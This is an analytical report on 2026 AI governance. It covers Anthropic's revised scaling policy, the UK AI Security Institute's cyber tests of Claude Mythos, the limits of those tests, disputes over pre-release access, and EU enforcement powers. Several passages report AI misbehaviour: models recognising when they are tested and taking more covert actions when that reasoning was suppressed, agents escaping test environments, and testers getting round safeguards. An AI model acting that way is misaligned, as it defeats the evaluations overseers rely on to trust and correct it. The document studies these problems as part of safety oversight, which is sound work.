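Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the equivalent of OpenAI's framework. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

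Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The argument has some merit, because a pause by one company reduces the danger from its own models but may also hand customers, researchers and political attention to a rival with weaker protections. Withdrawing a promise is also arguably more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it when it becomes hard to keep.

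Critics object that almost any company can use this reasoning at almost any time, because a competitor is nearly always close behind and can say the same. Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. An unconditional promise is most useful when competition is fierce, since that is when executives are most tempted to continue. Before the revision, Anthropic's safety staff could have pointed to a commitment to stop, but now they would first have to win an argument about how far ahead the company was.

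Anthropic said in August that its commitment to safe development hadn't changed and that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Later that year it delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported. Either company's behaviour would have been hard to predict from its rules, since Anthropic slowed down after dropping its promise to pause, and OpenAI carried on with part of the work despite keeping its rule about halting.

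OpenAI came to agree with part of Anthropic's argument. It said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Altman and Brockman proposed common standards so that a more careful company wouldn't fall behind. These would also help safety staff, because executives could no longer reject a delay by arguing that a rival wouldn't accept one.

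### Rules that their author can change

A company can get around its own rule without breaking it by rewriting the rule, as Anthropic did with its commitment, or by deciding for itself what would satisfy it, as OpenAI did with the Critical standard. A company can also narrow a promise when carrying it out. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi accuses OpenAI of doing this with Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

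Publishing rules still makes them harder for a company to change. Anthropic had to explain its revision in public and face criticism, which it could have avoided if the rules had been a private understanding between its chief executive and its researchers. Publication protects the rules better when the company also lists its changes and the reasons for them. Stelling and colleagues note that without such a list, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a weaker commitment.

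The law can further deter companies from breaking their safety commitments. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for violating it, and the EU's code of practice also asks for one. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it met these requirements, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its internal practice (OpenAI, 2026). Companies may therefore have a legal reason to make modest public promises and keep their more ambitious rules in documents they hope courts won't enforce.

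California's fine is at most $1 million per violation. For a company valued at $1.25 trillion that is

$1,000,000 / $1,250,000,000,000 = 0.00008%

of its value, and Stelling and colleagues add that it's legally unclear what would count as a violation. Executives are unlikely to cancel a release to avoid such a fine. They may worry more about a lawsuit that forces them to hand over internal messages, because those could show that safety staff advised against a release and that the leadership went ahead anyway.

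## Do better measurements bring more influence?

OpenAI's own tests seem to have contributed to its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, so better tests might give a safety research group more influence. AISI is a good case to examine because testing is its main job and, in April 2026, it published a result that British ministers quoted within days.

### What makes a test mature

A mature test measures the risk people are worried about, gives similar results when repeated, is used by other organisations, and leads to an action that people agreed on beforehand. Few tests of AI models do well on all four.

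It is often hard to tell whether a test measures the real risk. In AISI's simulated network Cooling Tower, a model has to attack industrial equipment. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first tried it, it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure revealed little about whether it could attack the equipment. High scores can also mislead. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that if a model recognises a published test and looks up the answers, its score partly measures its skill at web research.

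Testers need to repeat tests because a model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested leading models on realistic simulated networks and found that their performance was unstable across repeated runs. Testers also need to record which version they used, since developers keep changing models without renaming them. Even a test that produces the same score every time can leave out much of what it is supposed to measure, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes.

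The time horizon, a measure developed by the research non-profit METR, has spread between organisations. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. The AI Security Institute (AISI) applied the method to hacking and estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results for software engineering imply 4.2 months, and similar answers from two organisations using different tasks are more persuasive than either answer alone. Such agreement is still unusual for AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that systematic evaluations of their reliability were limited and "lack standardisation". In June AISI released parts of its evaluation software, which should make it easier for others to use the same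 methods.

A measurement leads to a decision when there is an agreed action for a given result, as in OpenAI's rule about halting development at the Critical threshold. AISI has no regulatory powers, so it can't attach a consequence like that to its own tests.

### Three successes in ten attempts

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected organisations, so they could use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Within a week, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

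The testers first used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and find hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each exercise tests a skill in isolation, and a real attack may require dozens of steps across several machines. AISI had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

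Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Ten attempts are a small sample. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with what happened:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

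where p is the observed rate (0.3), n is the number of attempts (10), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This comes to

0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%.

So the model might finish one time in nine or three times in five. Even its lead over Opus 4.6, which finished none of its ten attempts, could be luck if we look only at completed attacks. If the two models were equally good and three of their twenty attempts happened to succeed, the probability that all three would belong to Mythos Preview is

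10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 ≈ 0.11.

The gap in the average number of steps makes luck a less likely explanation.

A first success can still be a good reason to change a decision, because it shows that the model can do the task at all. The exact rate also matters less if an attacker can keep trying. At the bottom of the interval, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.108)²⁰ ≈ 0.90

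of succeeding at least once. At the top of the interval, three attempts would be enough. A minister deciding whether to warn companies would probably do the same thing in either case.

This reasoning assumes that failed attempts don't alert anyone, which was true in AISI's simulation but may not be in a real company. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network. AISI said that it therefore couldn't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) found that, across its simulated networks, AI attackers had success rates of 41–100% when nobody opposed them and 0–55% when the researchers added AI defenders. Running The Last Ones a thousand times would have given AISI a very precise success rate, but it wouldn't have shown how the model would do against a bank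 with a competent security team.

AISI's April figures also came from an early version of the model. Anthropic's partners had received a much stronger one, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The Wilson interval for 6 out of 10 is 31% to 83%, which overlaps with the earlier interval, so the results on The Last Ones alone can't establish that the newer version was better. But Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests, including AISI's, and estimated that the stronger version was seven months ahead of the previous trend (with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months). The result that ministers quoted in April therefore probably understated what the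 version companies had could do.

### Who acted on the result

On 15 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told business leaders in a letter that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain a basic security certificate, and sign up to a free government warning service. They acknowledged that the government already recommended these measures against ordinary attacks.

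The test probably affected when the ministers wrote and how urgent they sounded, but it had little effect on what they asked for. They might well have written without it, since Anthropic had already described the model as dangerous and OpenAI had expanded its cyber programme the night before, which they also mentioned. AISI's main contribution may have been to let ministers cite a public body instead of a company with a product to promote.

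Six days later Natalie Black, a director at the communications regulator Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services (Black 2026, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*). She linked to AISI's evaluation and told the operators to assess the risks from frontier models under their existing security duties. She also said Ofcom would contact them to check their progress, which gave her letter more practical force than the ministers' letter. But she cited the ministers' letter too, so she may have been following their lead.

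The evidence that AISI influenced the financial authorities is much weaker. On 15 May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told financial firms to prepare for attacks that use frontier AI. The statement the FCA published names neither AISI nor Mythos. The authorities said they didn't intend to introduce new expectations, but Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) interprets the statement as a clear signal of how the regulator would apply its existing rules. The authorities could also get information directly from Anthropic. According to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), the company had agreed, at the request of the Bank's governor, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body, on weaknesses Mythos had found.

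Anthropic decided to restrict the model before AISI published anything. AISI had tested the model before its release and may have shared its findings privately, but there is no public evidence that those findings changed the company's plans.

| Response | Cited AISI's test? | New requirement? | Evidence that the test had influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts access, 7 April | No, AISI had not yet published | Limited who could use the model | None in public |
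| Ministers' letter, 15 April | Yes | No | Moderate for timing and tone, weak for content |
| Ofcom's letter, 21 April | Yes | No | Moderate for the warning, but ministers had written first |
| Financial authorities' statement, 15 May | No | No | Weak |

AISI got this attention with a test that was mature in only some respects. It had ten attempts, no defenders and no agreed consequence, but it was new, easy to explain and ready while people were still arguing about the model. A study with a hundred attempts against a professional security team would have been a better measurement, but it probably would have arrived after the ministers had sent their letter.

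### Numbers without recommendations

AISI had started publishing its results on a larger scale only four months earlier. Until then it had shared them mainly within government and with AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems. Among other things, AISI found that:

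- the best models completed half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024;
- success on tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself to other computers rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though no model had tried to do this spontaneously;
- testers could get round the safeguards of every system they tried.

AISI deliberately left the policy conclusions of its Trends Report to others. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations", and Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* noted AISI's care to avoid making them. But the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) said that the findings would inform policy decisions and help AI companies decide what to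 release.

AISI has good reasons for this restraint. It needs companies to keep giving it their models, and they may be less willing if they expect each test to end in a call for regulation. A minister who dislikes regulation can also accept AISI's figures more easily if they come without a proposal for it. Restraint also protects AISI's reputation for accuracy, which could suffer if its researchers proposed laws, since they are experts in testing models and might design laws badly.

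The drawback is that other people decide what the numbers mean. Kendall and Jarvis's letter called Mythos "substantially" more capable than earlier models, while Black's letter, describing the same evaluation, called it "incrementally" more capable. Neither letter mentioned that the simulated network had no defenders. Journalists also disagreed. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* presented the result as a warning, whereas Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, thought it was still unclear whether Mythos was as great a threat as Anthropic claimed.

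Kendall and Jarvis also wrote that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months. AISI's published estimate was 4.7 months, and it applied to the length of hacking tasks, not to capabilities in general. The rounding makes a noticeable difference over a year:

2^(12/4) = 8, but 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9.

The ministers may have had a newer figure that accounted for Mythos. The change of wording is harder to defend, because a model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable or twice as dangerous.

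Something similar happened with the findings on safeguards. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get round the newer one's restrictions on certain kinds of malicious request. The press release described this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations and presented it as part of "huge strides". AISI did say that safeguards were improving, but it also said they varied a good deal between models, so a comparison of two models is poor evidence about the whole industry.

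*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that decision-makers may not understand the safety documents they rely on, especially when staff work under time pressure and AI writes some of the documents. It proposes that decision-makers show they can explain the evidence, reason from it, use it to make predictions, challenge it, and revise their view when it changes. So far, the method has been worked through only for a fictional robotics company and the argument of a book, and its tests of understanding haven't been tried on real decision-makers.

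Cabinet ministers are unlikely to sit such a test, but AISI could get some of the benefit more easily by stating in advance what each possible result would mean. For example, it could say that a model that regularly takes over a defended network should count as a threat to ordinary companies. Ministers would still choose the policy, but they would find it harder to exaggerate the result or play it down. AISI's Mythos evaluation already went somewhat beyond reporting numbers by advising organisations to install security updates and control who has access to their systems. AISI holds back mainly on what governments should require of AI companies, where its advice would be most likely to annoy the companies it depends on.

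### What current tests can't establish

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in *Under the radar?* (2024) that tests of a model can't by themselves show that products built on it are safe in real use. Work published in 2026 suggests that the problem remains and that more capable models have made parts of it worse.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of whether AI systems have properties that could make them hard to control, such as a tendency to deceive people strategically. Three of the researchers separately judged whether each study measured the intended property, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment, then took a majority vote. A study that failed any of these criteria counted as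 speculative at best.

None of the 19 studies was rated highly for how well its findings would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for six of the eight properties, including deception, as "weakly plausible". These ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. The evidence leaned against models understanding their own situation, and the results of the two studies of self-replication conflicted. Three of the six researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so they had no obvious reason to be hard on this evidence. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, and the newest systems may behave differently.

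For the most dangerous behaviour, better evidence may be impossible to get responsibly. The most realistic way to find out whether a model would escape human control is to give it a real opportunity, and nobody should run that experiment. Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't demand the same standard of proof for every kind of risk. That seems right, because otherwise the risks that are most dangerous to test would be the last to get attention. But it makes the safety groups' case harder to argue, since executives can reasonably ask why they should delay a product on evidence that the researchers themselves call weak.

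Some models can also tell when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, couldn't treat its own test results as reliable evidence of how well the model was aligned with its developers' intentions. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo suggests that this awareness changes behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* recounts that a model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test. A reassuring result may therefore only show that the model behaves well when it thinks it is being tested.

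Tests also become less useful as models improve. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in AISI's main set of hacking exercises on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, say that assessments now probably need people actively defending the systems, which makes them more complex and expensive and makes the results depend on the defenders' skill. Adding defenders makes a test more realistic but may also make it harder to repeat. A group can spend years making its measurements valid and consistent, then have to start again when a new model completes every task.

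### Is evidence or political will in shorter supply?

Some advocates of stricter AI rules think better tests are unnecessary because governments and companies already know enough to act. Considerable evidence supports this view. Stelling and colleagues found that AI companies could greatly improve their governance by copying one another. After the Mythos test, British ministers asked businesses to take precautions that the government had been recommending for years. When American city officials were asked what would help them adopt successful trials, they ranked stronger evidence near the bottom. On this view, safety groups should spend less time on research and more time talking to people in power, repeatedly and in plain terms.

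These advocates also argue that people can explain away almost any finding. Mythos was a fairly dramatic demonstration, but The Record reported that some researchers, including security expert Bruce Schneier, warned against overstating the immediate threat because earlier AI tools had prompted similar alarm. An official who accepts that AI is good at hacking may also see no connection with loss of control, the risk many safety researchers wanted governments to consider.

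Anka Reuel and colleagues made the opposing case in 2024, arguing that governments can't enforce rules on AI without the technical tools to check whether companies comply. The EU's code of practice, for example, lists loss of control among four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess, so the political will to write the rule evidently existed. But Uuk and colleagues found no study of that risk whose results could be relied on outside the laboratory. A company could meet its obligation by running a weak test that gave a reassuring result, and a regulator would have little basis for objecting.

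This argument is strongest for rules that depend on how dangerous a model is. A government that wants to ban the release of models capable of taking over a defended network needs a test that can identify them, and AISI said in April that it didn't yet have one. Other rules need much less science. A government can require companies to report serious incidents, or protect employees who raise concerns, without a validated measure of deception, so a shortage of research is not a good reason for failing to do so.

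April 2026 is a useful case for this dispute because the evidence changed suddenly while the ministers stayed the same. They wrote to businesses within eight days of Anthropic's announcement, so new evidence could clearly get their attention. But neither they nor the regulators who wrote afterwards imposed any new duties, and nobody had agreed beforehand what should follow from such a result. A more precise test would probably not have led to new duties, though a rule already in place might have. Ministers would have had to be willing to adopt that rule before they knew which company's model would trigger it first.

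## What happens when a public institute needs companies' permission to test?

AISI was able to test Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because Anthropic allowed it. On 1 September the company released a later model, Mythos 5.1, without giving AISI access, and the institute had no legal power to require it. Good tests and ministers' attention help an institute little if it can't access the model.

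### What a voluntary agreement provides

AISI receives models before release under agreements with the main AI developers. Its researchers look for dangerous capabilities and ways around the safeguards, then tell the company what they find. The company decides what to fix and when to release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. A developer therefore has a self-interested reason to take part, because it gets a security check that it would otherwise have to pay specialists to do.

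Public descriptions of the agreements leave out much of what would matter in a dispute, such as how many days the testers get, whether they may test a version without safeguards, and whether the company can delay publication. AISI's past publications offer some evidence on the last question. It published its Mythos Preview results within a week of Anthropic's announcement. It later published a post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This suggests AISI can publish findings a company might not like, although Anthropic had by then admitted that its agents had escaped from test environments.

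The American government relies on similar agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in 2024 and had updated them by the time Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. In June President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary process" in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before wider release. The order also ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

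If a company refuses, AISI has few options. It can tell Parliament or ask a minister to intervene. It can also wait and test the released model as a customer would, but only if anyone can buy access to it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to organisations it had approved, because of what the model could do. Testing after release is therefore least likely to work for the models that developers consider most dangerous.

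AISI had trouble with access from the beginning. In 2024 the House of Commons science committee reported that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The MPs asked the next government to name any developers that had refused, since refusing went against what the companies had agreed at the Bletchley summit. Naming them was the strongest sanction available, because refusing broke no law. At the time, AISI denied press reports that it lacked the access it wanted.

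### Washington's part in the decision

By 2026, a developer's willingness was no longer enough for a public institute to test its models. That June, the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, barring foreigners from using them. American officials had found a way around the models' safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of a Financial Times report.

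About two weeks after the restrictions began, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, a source told Axios. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Two people later told CNBC that the administration was deciding which organisations could use both companies' most advanced models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called the arrangement voluntary.

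A company can turn down a request, but OpenAI received this one just after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market. The word "voluntary" may describe the law accurately but give a poor idea of how free OpenAI was to refuse.

British ministers were still confident about AISI's position. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to both Mythos and Fable before release. Others in government seem to have been less sure. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access would mean.

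### The dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic said publicly that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a group of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad. It didn't explain why AISI, which had tested its earlier models, was not in the first group. An unnamed source in the British government told the Financial Times that national security officials feared this was the start of a trend. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but had no confirmation.

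Parliament also had difficulty getting answers. On 7 September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier and had heard nothing definite until that week. In a letter to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, the same month, de Zoete acknowledged that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to anyone outside the United States, but pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

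His letter also defended partial access, saying that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps" (quoted in Mint's *White House wants US review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). This is a fair point about capabilities, because if several companies reach the same level of hacking skill within weeks of each other, testing one of their models gives the government a good idea of what is coming. But each company builds its own safeguards, so a test of Astra couldn't show how well Anthropic's worked. That mattered because Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards than Anthropic's ordinary products.

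On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Politico relied on a senior administration official and another person, both anonymous. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Neither company would comment, and the White House didn't answer Politico or Bloomberg. The request is well supported, since US and British officials both described it, but none of the three parties has confirmed it on the record.

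The American official's explanation is harder to accept at face value. The official said the models came from American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet AISI had tested Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra before their release. Both can be true if American agencies finished with those models early enough for AISI to test them too. In that case the policy determined who tested first, and AISI couldn't test before release in September because the companies released their models before its turn came. Delay would then do much the same damage as refusal, because a test that starts after the release can't affect the decision to release.

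The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request that AI developers not share models. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The day after the Telegraph report, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed in a speech that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

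That statement is on the record, but it establishes less than the headlines suggested. Gemini 4 Argon is Google's model, and the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan didn't list the other models, so he left open whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quoted him speaking of work to "retain" access, and The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that testing had "resumed".

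The length of the interruption depends on the same ambiguity. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, and by the day of Narayan's speech that was

29 days in September + 12 days in October = 41 days.

Such a model can change within six weeks. AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview only about a month after its first results.

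### Why access came back

Narayan credited diplomacy, citing a meeting of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and talks at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change himself, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. If this is right, AISI's access to British ministers helped it get access to American models, and the quality of its tests mattered mainly because it gave ministers a reason to lobby.

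But the White House had asked for a delay until its own review, so AISI would presumably have received some of the models anyway. American policy was also changing for other reasons. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, a surprising step for an administration that had resisted binding rules. British lobbying may have brought the change forward by weeks, or it may only have coincided with it. A record of when the American agencies finished reviewing each model would help settle this.

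Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, telling Bloomberg that a country dependent on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The queue could also lengthen again without anyone intending it. AISI's American counterpart has a much smaller budget than AISI, and if it does most of the American reviews, AISI will have to wait for it.

By the end of November, Britain had not given AISI a right to test. In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The government also planned to amend its cyber security bill to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents, but incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. When Andy Burnham announced his international plans on 30 November, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered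 them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but 10 Downing Street did not announce a duty to accept it.

A British law requiring tests before sale would help if a company were reluctant to allow testing, but much less if the American government were. If the US government forbade a developer to share a model and British law required it, the developer could obey both only by not selling the model in Britain, which would then get neither the test nor the product. The law might not have applied to a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain.

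### The European Union's legal powers

The EU's AI Office doesn't have to ask. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, and if these aren't enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can require access for that purpose, including to source code. It can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a company that breaks the rules or refuses access. The maximum fine is

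the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × T,

where T is the company's annual worldwide turnover. The percentage takes over once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk €300 million, which executives would take more seriously than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

| | AISI | US government | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it require access to a model? | No | Not under its testing agreements | Yes, to check compliance with the AI Act |
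| When does it usually see the model? | Before release | Before release | Once the provider is subject to EU rules |
| What can it do if a company refuses? | Complain, or test the released product | Fall back on other powers, such as export controls | Fine the company or restrict the model |

The Office's powers might still not have produced an early test of Mythos 5.1, because the Act covers companies that place models on the European market and Anthropic was offering this one only to American organisations. AISI's voluntary agreements, when they work, give it access to models before they reach that market. The Office is stronger once a model is on the market, because a company that wants European customers can't simply stop answering its questions.

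By the end of November, the Office had held these powers for less than four months, too short a time to judge it by the number of fines. A case normally begins with a request for information, and the company gets a chance to respond. The threat of an evaluation may also lead companies to provide better documents without one, and outsiders would not see that effect.

It is less certain that the Office can make full use of an evaluation. It was slow to find a head for its AI safety unit in 2024, but that evidence is old, and the Act lets the Office appoint independent experts to do evaluations for it. Someone in the Office still has to know what to ask the experts for and when to distrust a reassuring answer. Uuk and colleagues documented that the evidence on loss of control is poor, which makes this difficult even for specialists. AISI has had skilled testers but no right to demand a model.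 The Office could have that right but lack the skilled staff, which would be easier to fix because a government can hire people faster than it can pass a law.

### Does dependence lead to capture?

Capture happens when a public body comes to serve the interests of the industry it is meant to oversee, and it can happen without bribery. An institute that needs companies' permission to test may learn to avoid upsetting them without being told to.

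Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how the AI industry might capture American policy. The experts worried mainly that it would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. They most often mentioned four channels of influence:

- agenda-setting (15 interviews), where companies steer which problems and solutions policymakers consider;
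- advocacy (13), which includes lobbying;
- academic capture (10), where industry money and ties affect what researchers study or say;
- information management (9), where companies control what policymakers find out.

These numbers count the interviews in which a channel came up and don't measure how much it affected policy. Lobbying leaves public records, and academic funding often does too, but officials may not notice when a company keeps information from them. Nine out of 17 may therefore understate how much information management matters. The sample is also small, and the study concerned American policymaking in general, not institutes that test models.

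Information management is nevertheless the channel most relevant to AISI, because a voluntary agreement lets a developer choose which version of a model to share and how long before release. Anthropic shared an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview with AISI. Nobody has shown that it meant to mislead AISI, and testing early means testing an early version. But if Anthropic had meant to mislead, ministers would have been misled in the same way.

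Critics can also point to the government's wider links with AI companies. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that Matt Clifford, who helped set up AISI's forerunner and later advised the prime minister on AI, now leads international affairs at Anthropic. In October Clifford praised the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic had promised up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The government was putting in £100 million, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, and they go to the lab, not to AISI. Still, building a lab around the two companies' models gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with them.

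None of this shows that AISI has softened a finding, and its post on Mythos 5 is some evidence that it hasn't. AISI's reluctance to recommend rules for AI companies is a more plausible sign of capture. But AISI has other reasons for that reluctance besides its need for access, so outsiders can't tell from the reluctance alone whether the institute is captured or prudent.

AISI's defenders reply that its closeness to the companies made early testing possible, and the history gives them some support. In 2024 MPs reported that the institute couldn't get access to some models. Two years later, with no change in the law on access, it was among the first organisations in the world to see Mythos and Fable. De Zoete's letter credited "trusted relationships", and companies have good reason to keep a model away from testers who might leak its secrets or publish unfinished results.

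The companies' own interests may explain as much of the improvement as trust does. As models became better at hacking, developers had more use for AISI's testers and more to lose from releasing a model with an undiscovered flaw. A good relationship also didn't guarantee access. AISI was "in daily conversation" with Anthropic, according to de Zoete, but in September 2026 it didn't get Mythos 5.1 or, as Bloomberg reported, an explanation. Anthropic excluded every organisation outside the United States, so it probably wasn't punishing AISI for its critical post about Mythos 5, but an institute with a legal right to test wouldn't have to consider that possibility.

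Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software. AISI could also help set requirements for private testing firms that want government work, and Britain's accreditation service could certify the firms that qualify. This would give AISI some influence over how others test models, including models it has no access to. But it would require a wider mandate and more work from staff who are already in demand. Much of AISI's present authority also comes from having tested the newest models itself.

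### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed another way for outside evaluators to get early access. He argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they should have permanent access to AI companies so that they could verify safety measures (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). Anthropic pledged to grant this access without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

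Permanent access would fill a gap in AISI's arrangements, because testers who receive a nearly finished model can't see what happens during training. OpenAI's incident of 20 September happened during a training run, which continued for more than two hours after the alarm. An embedded evaluator could have asked that day why stopping the run took so long, and could check whether a company follows its safety framework when nobody outside the company is watching. An American evaluator would also be less exposed than AISI to White House restrictions on sharing models abroad.

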